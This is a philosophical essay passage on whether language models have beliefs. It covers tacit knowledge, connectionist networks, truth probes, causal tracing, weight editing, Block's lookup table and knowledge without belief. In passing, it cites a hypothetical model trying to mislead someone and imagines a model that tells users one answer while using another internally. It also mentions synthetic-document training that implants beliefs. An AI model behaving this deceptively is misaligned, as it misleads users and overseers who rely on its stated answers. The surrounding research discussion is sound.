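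The patient's explanation was fluent and plausible, but the reason he gave had not caused his hand to move. A higher-level explanation in Jackson and Pettit's style allows each of a believer's dispositions to have its own unrelated cause, so it cannot distinguish this patient from someone whose speech and actions come from the same state. The difference doesn't matter for most everyday purposes, because ordinary people's speech and actions seldom have separate causes like this. No one has comparable experience with networks to show that the same is true of them.

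### Several dispositions with one source

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a way to take causal structure into account in explaining how people understand language, without assuming inner sentences. Suppose a language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Joining each name to each predicate gives a hundred sentences. "Fa" means that John is bald, "Ga" that John is happy, and "Fb" that Harry is bald.

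One theory of this language has a hundred axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has 21, of which ten specify whom each name refers to, ten specify what each predicate applies to, and one specifies that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to whatever its name refers to. Both theories assign the same meanings to the hundred sentences, so a speaker who understands every sentence fits both. Which theory does the speaker tacitly know?

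Evans answered that to know a theory tacitly is to have a disposition for each axiom, and that a disposition in this sense is a real state of the speaker that causes many different responses. Someone who tacitly knows the short theory has a single state involved in understanding each of the ten sentences containing "a", whereas someone who tacitly knows the long one has ten separate states for those sentences. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, describes the view as requiring a theory of meaning to reflect the causal structure of the physical states, presumably in the brain, that constitute these dispositions.

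This difference affects how people gain and lose the ability. Suppose a speaker hears "Fk", which contains a new name, and learns that it means that Kate is bald. If the speaker has one state per word, they should then understand "Gk" and the other eight sentences about Kate without further teaching. If an injury then makes that speaker forget what "a" refers to, they should stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it. A speaker with one state per sentence could stop understanding "Fa" and still understand "Ga".

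Martin Davies refined the idea by requiring the speaker's causal structure to mirror the structure of the theory. Wherever the theory derives several meanings from one axiom, a single state of the speaker must help to cause the corresponding judgements. As a further test, he proposed that if the speaker comes to think that "a" refers to someone else, all ten judgements should change together.

The state only has to affect the speaker's judgements in the pattern that the axiom describes. It doesn't have to be structured like a sentence, with parts that stand for "a", "refers to" and "John".

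The periodic table provides a similar case. For the ten elements in the row from scandium to zinc, asking which element is a given number of places to the left or right of another gives 90 questions with an answer inside the row. A model could learn the 90 answers separately, or it could store the atomic number of each element and calculate the answers from those. Erasing cobalt's number would make the second model lose the answers to the 18 questions that start from cobalt or have it as the answer, and keep the other 72. The first model could lose one answer and keep the rest.

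The shared source in this example is the atomic number of cobalt, so no separate state stores the proposition that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese. A representationalist who counts only stored contents as beliefs would say that the model doesn't believe this proposition. On Evans's approach, the answer about manganese and the 17 other answers are all effects of one piece of tacit knowledge about where cobalt belongs.

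To count as the source of the answers about cobalt, a state also has to affect them while having little effect on unrelated answers. The last layer doesn't meet this condition, because every answer a network gives passes through it. Damaging it would spoil all 90 answers and the model's ability to use French.

### Two small networks

Ramsey and colleagues argued in 1990 that some networks lack beliefs as everyday psychology understands them. In everyday psychology, they said, beliefs are functionally discrete, have meanings, and cause behaviour and other beliefs. They called this set of assumptions propositional modularity. Functional discreteness means, among other things, that a person can gain or lose one belief at a time. For example, someone may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

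They then trained Network A to classify sixteen propositions about animals as true or false. Ten were true, such as that dogs have fur, and six were false, such as that fish have legs. The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input was sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalised a little, classifying "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false, though neither was in its training set.

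Such a network stores all its information in 68 connection weights and five biases, which are numbers that the network adds to its sums. Each weight and bias contributes to the answers about many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition played a causal role in a particular answer. They then trained Network B in the same way on the same propositions plus one more, that fish have eggs. The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no single part of Network B stored the new fact. On their view, the networks that accept that dogs have fur share nothing else that could support a law, so they form a "chaotically disjunctive set".

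They concluded that if human memory works like Network A, there are no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no caloric, the fluid that chemists once thought was heat. They didn't claim to know whether memory does work that way.

Two training runs on the same sixteen propositions would normally end with different weights if they started from different random values. So the differences in weights between the two networks do not show how much of the network one new fact takes up.

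One of the objections that Ramsey and colleagues answered is very close to dispositionalism. Ned Block and Frank Jackson had suggested, roughly, that the belief that dogs have fur is the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern in its hidden units, (21, 75, 73, 12) in Network A, when it receives that proposition. The pattern lasts only as long as the input, but the disposition is always there, as a standing belief should be. Ramsey and colleagues replied that the same weights produce all of these dispositions, which makes them inseparable, so no one could say that Clouseau's disposition concerning the train was active on Tuesday while his disposition concerning the hotel was inactive.

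This reply works against anyone who accepts propositional modularity. A dispositionalist like Schwitzgebel does not, and would say that everyday psychology includes no view about what happens between the input and the output. Bogdan (2015) similarly argues that common-sense psychology is not committed to a definite architecture of the mind. Egan adds in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that connectionism may fail to vindicate everyday psychology without showing it to be false. Quantum physics also fails to vindicate our ordinary view of tables and chairs, but it does not show that there are no tables and chairs.

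Other critics accepted that beliefs need some inner structure, and looked for it in the network. Andy Clark argued that Ramsey and colleagues had described networks at too low a level. Researchers can compare the patterns that different inputs produce in the hidden units and group similar ones together. In NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, the patterns fell into groups such as vowels and consonants, and networks that started from different random weights ended up with similar groups. Networks whose weights differ everywhere can therefore share features that support generalisations. This answers the charge that they have nothing in common, but it is weaker support for standing beliefs, because the groups consist of temporary patterns.

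Paul Smolensky defended belief in 1995 by looking for mathematical properties of the network that could support laws. For example, we can treat all 73 numbers in Network A as one point in a space with 73 dimensions. The networks that accept that dogs have fur then fill a region of that space, and being in the region is a lasting property that very different networks can share. But Network A is in the regions for many propositions at once, so we can't tell from its position which of them mattered on a particular occasion, which was the question in Alice's case.

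Ramsey and colleagues had assumed that if two pieces of information share all their units and connections, one cannot be causally active without the other. In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel constructed a network as a counterexample. It shows that the inference is invalid, but not that Network A, or a human brain, works like their network.

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they had not ruled out a hidden system of discrete encoding in a network, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. In 1990 they could reasonably leave it to their critics to find one, but researchers now have much better tools for looking.

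### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out the conditions an internal state of a language model must meet to count as a belief. They look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a way for the model to mark a sentence as true or false and then use that mark in producing its output. Researchers usually look for the mark with truth probes. The activations for a sentence can be treated as a point in space, and if true sentences lie further along some direction than false ones, that direction is a candidate for the mark.

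| Standard | What it requires | Why it is hard to meet or test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer | Many other properties go along with truth on such questions, such as being easy to verify online |
| Coherence | The readings obey logic and survive rewording, so "cobalt is to the right of manganese" and "manganese is to the left of cobalt" get the same reading | Other properties obey logic too, such as being something most Westerners believe |
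| Uniformity | The same way of reading works for capitals, elements and everything else | The direction can differ even between "is" and "is not" sentences about the same cities |
| Use | The model relies on the state to decide what to write | Nobody knows the model's whole method, so it can be unclear what change to expect |

Each standard is a matter of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein argue that none is enough alone. One of the methods that failed on the word "not" had aimed only for accuracy. Its probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate once the test included negated sentences. Bürger and colleagues improved on this in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that they needed two directions rather than one, and with both they could separate true from false statements, including negated ones, in several openly available models.

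The standard of use concerns whether a stored content causes the answer. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested this in 2023 by giving models statements to judge and altering the activations along the supposed direction of truth. If the model then systematically calls true statements false, it was probably using that direction. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push the internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model recommends a newspaper instead, that state was guiding its advice. They warn that the change to expect depends on the model's aims. A model trying to mislead someone also does better with true beliefs, so making one of its beliefs false might not make its advice worse.

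Herrmann and Levinstein think researchers should look inside a language model because its behaviour provides little evidence. They point out that the model can't collect its winnings from a bet and may not care about money. Their view now seems too pessimistic, since Smolin and Wilder got informative results from bets for points. But researchers still have to intervene on the model to find out what it does with the mark.

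A state that met all four standards would show that the model has a general way to mark sentences as true, but it would not be a belief about cobalt in particular. To find out what causes the answer "cobalt", researchers have to change a state with more specific content.

### Changing activations

The basic method is to change an internal state and see how the output changes. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues used a version of this called causal tracing. They gave a model an unfinished sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations as it predicted "Seattle". When they ran it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", the model no longer predicted "Seattle". Then they kept the noise but restored one recorded activation at a time. If restoring an activation brought "Seattle" back, that activation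 had carried information the model needed. The most important activations were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name.

Causal tracing shows where information passes through a network. A stronger test is to replace one stored content with another and check whether the answer changes exactly as predicted. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a group of features (recurring patterns they could interpret) for Texas. When they suppressed these and put in the features for California, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Adding noise would also have produced a wrong answer, but not "Sacramento". The model had a state with the content "Texas" that helped to cause "Austin", which is close to what we claim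 when we say that Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel.

The same study also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" that worked alongside the route through Texas, so the answer had two causes, as Alice's trip might. The study reports that the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts tried.

A judge could use the same approach for cobalt. If the model counts along the row from manganese, it should have a state for iron before it reaches cobalt. Replacing that state with one for vanadium should change the answer to chromium, the element after vanadium. If the model learned the answer as a single fact, the replacement should make no difference. The judge would then repeat the test while the model checks a chart and again while it works out a number of protons. If the same replacement changes all three answers in line with the order of the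 elements, the three answers have a shared source.

Researchers need to compare the altered activation with random changes of the same size. An altered activation may be unlike anything the network produces naturally, in which case a strange answer shows only that the researchers have broken something. An unchanged answer doesn't show that the altered state had no role. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that when one part of a language model was disabled, later parts often made up for some of the loss.

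### Changing the weights

A standing belief ought to involve the weights, which researchers can also change. After tracing the Space Needle fact and others like it, Meng and colleagues slightly changed the weights of one middle layer so that the model's internal pattern for a subject would retrieve a different fact. With one such edit, the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and most of its other answers stay the same.

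Editing bears directly on Ramsey and colleagues' argument. Critics had objected that a network would need massive retraining to learn one new proposition, whereas Henry needs only to hear where the keys are. An edit changes one answer quickly and leaves most others alone, as propositional modularity requires. But earlier tests of editing showed that the answers that should follow from an edited fact often don't change. Once Henry knows that the keys are in the refrigerator, he also knows that they are in the kitchen. An edit that changes one sentence but not its consequences is therefore more like teaching Henry to repeat a sentence than giving him a belief.

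A successful edit to a layer does not show that the model had stored the fact there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues studied GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and found almost no relation between the places that causal tracing had marked as important and the places where edits worked best. Edits often succeeded in layers that tracing had not picked out, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing results did.

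The result makes sense because information about the Eiffel Tower passes through many layers before the last one produces a word. A strong enough change in any of them can lead the network to answer "Rome", whatever the earlier layers supplied. A successful edit therefore shows that researchers can control the answer from the edited location, but not that the old fact was stored there. To show that, they would need different evidence, for instance that removing what is in that location makes the network lose the fact and little else.

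A successful edit does not prove that a model had a discrete belief which the edit replaced. Hase and colleagues leave open the possibility that facts have a location, because tracing and editing test different things and either could be misleading about where a fact is stored.

Wider changes, such as the training on synthetic documents that Slocum and colleagues used, may work differently. This training may have created one source for many dispositions or adjusted many dispositions separately, and behaviour alone does not distinguish the two. A researcher could test this by changing the baking temperature represented in one internal state of the retrained model and seeing whether the oven code and the maintenance budget change with it.

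### What a shared source would and would not prove

Suppose a judge does all this for cobalt and finds that one internal state, which the judge can alter without disturbing much else, affects the direct answer, the chart, the proton count and the bet. This would answer the causal objection for that model, since a specific state would cause the responses, and it could be active on one occasion and inactive on another. It would also be a good reason to expect the same content to appear in tasks the judge hasn't tried. Without this finding, the judge has only a list of successes that might have separate causes.

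Finding such a state would not show that the model contains a sentence about cobalt, because Evans meant his proposal to work without one. It also would not determine what the state is about, because Kripke's problem about addition applies to a single state that produces all of a model's sums just as it does to the sums themselves.

It also would not show that the state is a belief. Evans thought that tacit knowledge of a grammar was not belief. He compared a man who believes that a food is poisonous with a rat that has learned to avoid it. The man can use his belief to keep himself safe, to poison an enemy, or to make himself slightly ill and stay off work. The rat's state only keeps it from eating the food. A state that produces "cobalt" in reply to twenty wordings of one question is like the rat's, however cleanly the judge has isolated it. The chart and the bet matter because they put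 the same state to other uses.

Suppose instead that the judge finds two sources, one behind what the model tells users and one behind what it writes in its own charts, and that both currently produce cobalt. The model would pass every behavioural test in the earlier steps. But a later edit or further training could change what it tells users without changing its charts, so that it would give users one element and use another.

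## Deciding whether internal structure can overrule behaviour

Tests of a model's behaviour can conflict with what researchers find inside it. Suppose a model has every disposition that goes with believing that Paris is the capital of France, but researchers find no internal state with that content behind its answers. Anyone judging whether the model has this belief must decide whether the missing state is enough to conclude that it doesn't, despite its behaviour.

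Both theories allow some role for the search for internal structure, since that structure is evidence about untested dispositions. They conflict here only over a system that really has the whole dispositional profile but lacks the structure that representationalists require.

### Rudolfo's tax deadline

Schwitzgebel argues that such a system believes, using the example of Rudolfo, a tax lawyer from Alpha Centauri. Rudolfo quickly learns English, Chinese and Esperanto, eats oak trees whole and naps at the bottom of lakes. Schwitzgebel stipulates that Rudolfo also has the conscious experiences one would expect. Rudolfo files his clients' forms by 15 April and sincerely says that taxes are due then. He becomes anxious when a client is late, and he concludes that someone who filed on 1 April met the deadline.

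Schwitzgebel asks whether we would have to dissect Rudolfo, scan him or time his reactions before we could say he believes taxes are due on 15 April. If the representationalist says no, the right dispositions guarantee the right architecture, so requiring that architecture adds nothing. If the representationalist says yes, then without such tests we do not know whether Rudolfo believes it, however long we have worked with him. Schwitzgebel thinks the second answer violates common sense and ignores what we care about when we ascribe beliefs.

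A representationalist can resist the second half of the dilemma, because knowledge does not always require a guarantee. People knew that their wells contained water long before anyone could analyse it, even though an analysis could in principle have shown that it was something else. Similarly, Rudolfo's behaviour could be good evidence that he stores representations. But this defence fails if a scan finds none, because the representationalist then has to say that Rudolfo never believed there was a deadline, even while he is rushing to meet it.

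Schwitzgebel also considers the reverse case, a being whose low-level architecture is as similar to ours as possible, but who has no tendency to avoid plaid dungarees, think less of people who wear them, or agree with a friend who calls them hideous. If nothing is blocking these dispositions, it seems that the being does not find plaid dungarees hideous.

### A word for what Trina and Jordan share

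The representationalist could reserve the word "belief" for creatures with the right architecture and use another word, such as Schwitzgebel's "schmelief", for Rudolfo's state. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan, whose deep architecture is different, schmelieves it. Both would refuse to wear them and would quietly disapprove of a friend's pair. We would want a third word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and Schwitzgebel offers "lululieve". We would use it for new acquaintances, whose architecture we do not know, and for most everyday purposes. He concludes that "lululieve" means what we meant by "believe" all along, or should have meant.

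The argument is a good reason to have the common word, but it does not show that the narrower words are useless. Jade, for example, is two different minerals, and geologists need a name for each even though jewellers can manage with one. A psychologist studying how human memory works might similarly need a word that applies to Trina and not to Jordan. A judge who wants to know what a model will say, infer and do can probably manage with the common word, as the jeweller does.

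Trina and Jordan also have the same feelings about dungarees, so the argument does not extend directly to a language model, which may feel nothing. For such systems, Schwitzgebel uses the concept of belief*, which does not require experience. This change makes his position more vulnerable to the best-known opposing argument.

### Block's table of conversations

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), attacked the view that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, as opposed to being clever. He imagined a machine built as follows:

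1. English has finitely many words, so there are finitely many strings of sentences that people could type in an hour.
2. A large team of programmers records every string that reads as a conversation in which one party replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. When a person types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
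4. When the person types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on.

Block imagines a machine that can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, yet he says that it has the intelligence of a toaster and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that this thought experiment, known as "Blockhead", is often called a knockdown objection to the Turing Test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its typed replies from a person's.

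Block's argument is about intelligence, but a machine that doesn't think presumably has no beliefs either. His machine would still name Paris however the question was worded, plan journeys there, and correct people who said Lyon.

Block allows that a mind could work differently from ours. He imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, enjoy their films, and then discover that their psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they are not intelligent. Nothing in his argument counts against Rudolfo. He claims that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour disqualifies a system from being intelligent. He thinks the table lacks a certain richness of processing, though he admits he cannot say much about what that richness is.

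The machine could not exist in practice. Block reports an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes for the sake of argument that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of a hundred such sentences then gives

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible strings, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. A dispositionalist who relies on an imaginary tax lawyer from Alpha Centauri can hardly object to that.

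### What a dispositionalist can say about the table

One option is to accept that the table believes. Schwitzgebel points out that purely behavioural theories of belief already imply that a thing made of solid balsa wood would believe plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted exactly like a person who finds them hideous. People who accept this about balsa wood can accept it about a table, and they can add that treating the machine as a believer would predict its replies very well. But few people will find the conclusion credible, and Schwitzgebel supports his own theory by appealing to credible judgements about cases.

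Another option is to say that the machine lacks some of the dispositions. On Schwitzgebel's full account, a system that experiences nothing is at best an in-between believer, which is a more plausible verdict. But the machine will claim to be surprised whenever Aunt Bertha would be, and we doubt the claim because we know about the table. Internal structure then affects the verdict indirectly, as evidence about experience. This option is also unavailable to anyone asking only about belief*.

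The dispositionalist could object instead that the machine lacks cognitive dispositions, since it never seems to infer anything. But Schwitzgebel treats cognitive states as placeholders defined by their connections with behaviour and experience. Suppose someone tells the machine that the French government has moved to Lyon. The machine narrows its search to conversations that contain this news, where later replies take it into account. Its place in the table is therefore a state that makes certain text more likely later, as the fourth condition for belief* requires. One could insist that separate beliefs must be separate states, whereas the machine has only a single place in the table. But superficialism rules out such requirements on internal structure.

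The remaining option is to appeal to robustness. Schwitzgebel requires a believer to keep the pattern of dispositions across a wide variety of situations, and the table covers only an hour of conversation. Block replies that the programmers could prepare for a conversation of any given length, and that people have limits too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. A critic might say that a person could go on forever if we ignored death, boredom and limited memory, and that the machine could not. Block agrees, but points out that the critic has separated memory and motivation from the mechanisms that process language, and so is making claims about internal processes.

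Daniel Dennett, who responded to an early version of the paper in 1978, wanted to add the condition that an intelligent system must avoid a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block took this as a surrender because the condition concerns internal processing.

Requiring robustness excludes any table that somebody could actually build, because the right questions could expose gaps in it. The table Block imagined has no gaps within its time limit, so the requirement does not exclude it. The argument therefore succeeds against the claim that behaviour over any fixed period is enough for real belief. It is weaker against belief*, because having beliefs* only requires behaving as a believer would, which the table does.

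### Whether a language model is a table

A language model cannot be the machine that Block described. Even a network with a trillion weights stores only 10¹² numbers, far too few to list 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so it has to generate most of its replies by some more general method. It may still contain small tables, such as a memorised list of the 90 answers about the row of elements from scandium to zinc.

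Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) discusses this worry and cites two experiments against it. In one, Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The network first memorised the answers to its training sums and did badly on new ones. After much more training, it learned a general method that places the numbers on a circle, and it dropped the memorised answers. It got the training sums right both before and after the change, but its answers to new sums were very different.

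The other experiment used Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Othello has four possible opening moves. The researchers excluded all games with one particular opening from training, and the network did equally well on those games. They could tell from its activations whether a square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they altered the activations, its predicted moves changed accordingly. But Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that other researchers think the network chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules. Such a set of rules would be much smaller than a table of games, but it would still fall short of a grasp of how Othello works. Block's argument does not settle such a case, because he did not say how much richness is enough.

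Robustness is therefore the best of the three options for a language model. In the addition experiment, the network would answer new questions differently depending on whether it had memorised answers or learned a method, so a judge could tell which it had done without looking inside. The same probably applies to any memorised answers in a large model, provided the judge asks questions that the training text did not contain.

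Another of Block's examples is closer to a language model. He imagines a computer that contains a complete theory of your psychology and uses it to work out what you would say. Asked to name its favourite philosopher, it deduces that you would answer "Heraclitus" and produces that sound. Block suspects that it simulates your thoughts without having any of its own. We might suspect the same of a base model, which predicts what human writers would write. But Block admits that he has not completed this argument, and he attributes our low opinion of the table to its extremely simple processing. Working through a theory of someone's psychology is not simple, so we cannot assume that our judgement of the table carries over.

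### Representations without settled dispositions

In the puzzle about Rudolfo, his behaviour is in perfect order and only his architecture is in doubt. Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models are closer to the reverse case. They examine separately whether models have internal representations and whether models have robust dispositions to act. On representation, they survey theories that require an internal state to carry information, to cause behaviour, to support familiar patterns of reasoning, to share the structure of what it represents, or to have acquired its function through selection. They find good evidence that language models meet all five requirements.

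Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about action inconclusive. Agents that write software split a large goal into smaller ones, run tests and change their plans when something fails, and it is natural to describe this in terms of beliefs and desires. But their goals come from the user's instructions, and they start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Their behaviour also reflects several influences, including the original training, later training and the operator's prompt, with no clear order of priority. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs, because a small change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour.

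They expect the question to be easier for representationalists, since researchers can inspect every activation in a network. But a representationalist also requires the state to play the right role, and they doubt that a state counts as a belief if it does not guide behaviour stably from one prompt to the next. Finding the right state inside a model therefore cannot make up for missing dispositions, and a model that represents cobalt's position but uses it only occasionally would be a doubtful believer on either theory.

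### Two layers

Schwitzgebel relates dispositions to architecture through a "two-layer" metaphysics. The upper layer is the pattern of dispositions, which makes it true that someone believes a proposition. The lower layer is the architecture that gives a particular creature that pattern. It might be a language of thought in humans and something else entirely in Rudolfo. In a network, it would be the weights and the activations they produce.

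Philosophers describe a similar difference as one between a role and its realizer. The role of a doorstop is to hold a door open, and a brick or a rubber wedge can be the realizer. To find out why a particular doorstop slips, someone has to examine the object, but examining bricks won't show what a doorstop is. Schwitzgebel's own comparison is with evolution, which in its most general form requires only heritable traits with different rates of reproductive success. Living things meet that requirement through genes, and biologists can study the general process, the genes, or both.

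The two-layer view answers the complaint that dispositionalists reject cognitive science, because it leaves the lower layer for cognitive scientists to study. It does not settle whether "belief" names the role or whatever fills it. On David Lewis's view, "belief" names the filler, so a belief would be one kind of state in Trina and another in Rudolfo. Both would still be believers, and a judge would reach the same verdict about whether a network has beliefs on either reading.

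Schwitzgebel reports that he and Mandelbaum have converged on the two-layer view in conversation, and that it partly reconciles their positions. In a 2022 post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, he explains that they still disagree about whether people believe things in virtue of their dispositions or in virtue of the architecture underneath. He allows that this may be a minor dispute about human beings, in whom the two ordinarily occur together. The dispute is larger for networks, because nobody can assume the same of them. Schwitzgebel also still bets that human minds do not store and retrieve contents as simple as "there's beer in the fridge", and he wishes that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would not use the word "belief" for the states they study.

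In the discussion below the post, Schwitzgebel conceded that if Mandelbaum's account of the architecture were exactly right, there would be stronger scientific reasons to use "belief" for the stored states. He thought this would weaken his own case but might not destroy it. He had conceded more in a 2016 post on *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, where he wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism the day scientists could point to the exact structure a person has when they believe that their daughter is at school. That seems more than his argument requires, because the discovery would be about human beings, and Rudolfo would still file his forms without that structure.

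### If the ordinary concept is wrong about belief

Many people assume that a belief is something stored inside a person that makes them act. The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko thinks this assumption is part of the ordinary concept. If no such inner states exist, or if they do not form a natural kind, he thinks the concept is misleading and needs revision, but he does not conclude that nobody believes anything. Zawidzki, in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, identifies the key idea as the claim that a category can exist without being real. For example, the objects within a mile of the Eiffel Tower form a category that exists, but they are not a natural kind, and scientists have no need to treat them as one. On Posłajko's view, beliefs may exist in this way, and it can be both true and useful to say that someone has one.

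In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Posłajko replies to critics of this position, which Schwitzgebel calls a light-touch anti-realism. Schwitzgebel thinks the ordinary concept of belief is less unified than Posłajko supposes. People talk as if beliefs were inner causes, but they also ascribe beliefs to imaginary creatures without asking what is inside them. He therefore thinks we can make the concept precise in either direction and should choose on practical grounds.

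If Posłajko is right, failing to find a stored state for Paris would show that a popular theory of belief needs correcting, but not that the sentence "the model believes that Paris is the capital of France" is false. Schwitzgebel notes, though, that Posłajko mentions artificial systems only in passing, and invites him to say whether he would extend his view to them.

### Three outcomes

The arguments about Rudolfo and the table leave three possible outcomes for the original question of whether a network's weights represent a fact or only dispose the network to state it.

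| What happens to the question | What this needs | Verdict on a model with the whole profile and no separate state for Paris |
|---|---|---|
| It dissolves | Having the profile already counts as representing the fact | It believes, and represents the fact too |
| It becomes a question about implementation | The profile is enough for belief, and "representation" keeps a stricter meaning | It believes, by some means that researchers can investigate |
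| It returns | Belief requires a representation with the right causal role | It does not believe |

The question goes away only if "representation" is defined so loosely that representationalism becomes the same view as dispositionalism. Under that definition, Block's lookup table would represent everything its outputs are about. Representations also could no longer explain why a model has its dispositions, because having the representations would be the same as having the dispositions.

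The question becomes one about implementation only if Schwitzgebel is right about Rudolfo and Block's objection has a tolerable answer. Anyone who cannot accept that a table of conversations believes anything could add one exception, that behaviour does not count if it comes from looking up prepared replies. Internal structure could then overrule behaviour, so superficialism would be strictly false. But the exception would not require sentence-like representations or change the verdict on a language model that generates its replies.

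Finding representations in networks is not enough to reopen the question. Researchers also need a reason why a system without them, such as Rudolfo, does not believe. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer a scientific reason: beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and the generalisations about how beliefs are acquired, stored and changed determine what those relations are. On this theory, a network could contain a representation of the right fact and still not believe it, if its states did not change as beliefs do.

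The weights of a deployed model, which no conversation changes, are a plausible example of representation without belief. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Grace Helton's argument that nobody has a belief unless they can change it in response to strong evidence against it. They reply that models do revise their beliefs within a conversation, but allow that on Helton's argument the weights may hold only fixed representations, which guide action and inference without being beliefs. On that view, a model could believe that Paris is the capital of France while discussing France, but have no standing belief about it between conversations.

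## What has to be added before a disposition counts as knowledge

Suppose the judge decides that a model believes that Paris is the capital of France. It is tempting to add that the model knows it, but most philosophers think knowledge takes more than belief. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, summarise the standard analysis, on which a person knows P if and only if:

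1. P is true;
2. the person believes P;
3. the person is justified in believing P.

Many philosophers add a fourth condition to truth, belief and justification, because someone can meet those three by luck. Edmund Gettier made this problem famous in 1963. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) retells a typical case. John looks across a field and concludes that there is a sheep in it. The animal he sees is a dog, but a sheep is standing out of his view. His belief is true and he has a reason for it, but he is right only by accident.

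### Two models with the same profile

Two models could pass every test for the belief* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese, even though one learned this from chemistry textbooks and the other from web pages that all copy one author's guess. Both would name cobalt, correct faulty charts, bet on cobalt and keep that answer when a user doubts it. But if the author had guessed nickel, the second model would do all of this for nickel instead.

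Only the first model is a good candidate for knowledge. The models differ in how they came to have the profile, so testing it further will not distinguish them.

Behaviour does expose some kinds of luck. A model that answers "cobalt" to every question about that row of the table will get this one right and most of the others wrong. If the careless author also supplied the rest of the table, the second model will probably make mistakes about neighbouring elements, which should make the judge suspicious of its source. But if he guessed only once, the judge has to look at the training text to detect the luck.

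What would count as justification in a network is unsettled. Fierro and colleagues list several candidates, including tracing an answer back to training documents, a written derivation, and citations to sources, but they think nobody yet knows which are valid. The question hardly matters for the claim that Paris is the capital of France, since so many people in a position to know have written it.

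### The unconfident examinee

Knowledge may also not require belief. In 1966 Colin Radford described Jean, who feels certain that he knows no English history. When asked for dates, Jean gives several correct ones, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth I, though he thinks he is guessing. Radford found it plausible that Jean knew the date without believing it. David Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory, and the debate stalled.

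Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel wrote five stories to test on people who were not philosophers. They offered a candy bar to passers-by on a university campus in Wisconsin who would read one story and answer one question about it. For each story, thirty people said whether the character knew something, and another thirty said whether the character believed it.

| Story | "Knows" | "Believes" |
|---|---|---|
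| Kate panics in an exam and writes down the right date as a guess | 87% | 37% |
| Ben, lost in his music, drives towards a bridge he has read is closed | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet has good evidence that student athletes are as able as others, but treats them as less able | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie has just watched a horror film about taps and shouts when a friend turns one on | 83% | 30% |
| Tim insists that his wife is faithful, despite plain signs of an affair | 87% | 67% |

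Across the five stories, 77% of respondents said that the character knew and 41% that the character believed. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain the gap with Ryle's distinction between capacities and tendencies. On their account, people know something if they can get it right, and believe it if they tend to act and think accordingly. Juliet can act on what she has learned about athletes, but she usually doesn't.

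Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, reply that Kate does believe that Elizabeth died in 1603. She has no conscious conviction, but the information is still in her mind and guides what she writes. Her panic masks the belief, as packing material masks the fragility of a glass. They repeated the survey, asking each person both questions, and just over half said that Kate knew the date but did not believe it. When they explained that by "believe" they meant still holding the information in mind, even without being able to access it, 61% said that she both knew and believed it.

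This result is less impressive because the explanation counts stored information as belief, which dispositionalists deny. Another version of the survey is better evidence. Rose and Schaffer added Dave, who sleeps through the exam, and asked about his beliefs first, so that people would already have in mind a kind of belief that a sleeper can have. The largest group, 47%, then credited Kate with both knowledge and belief, and only about a fifth with knowledge alone.

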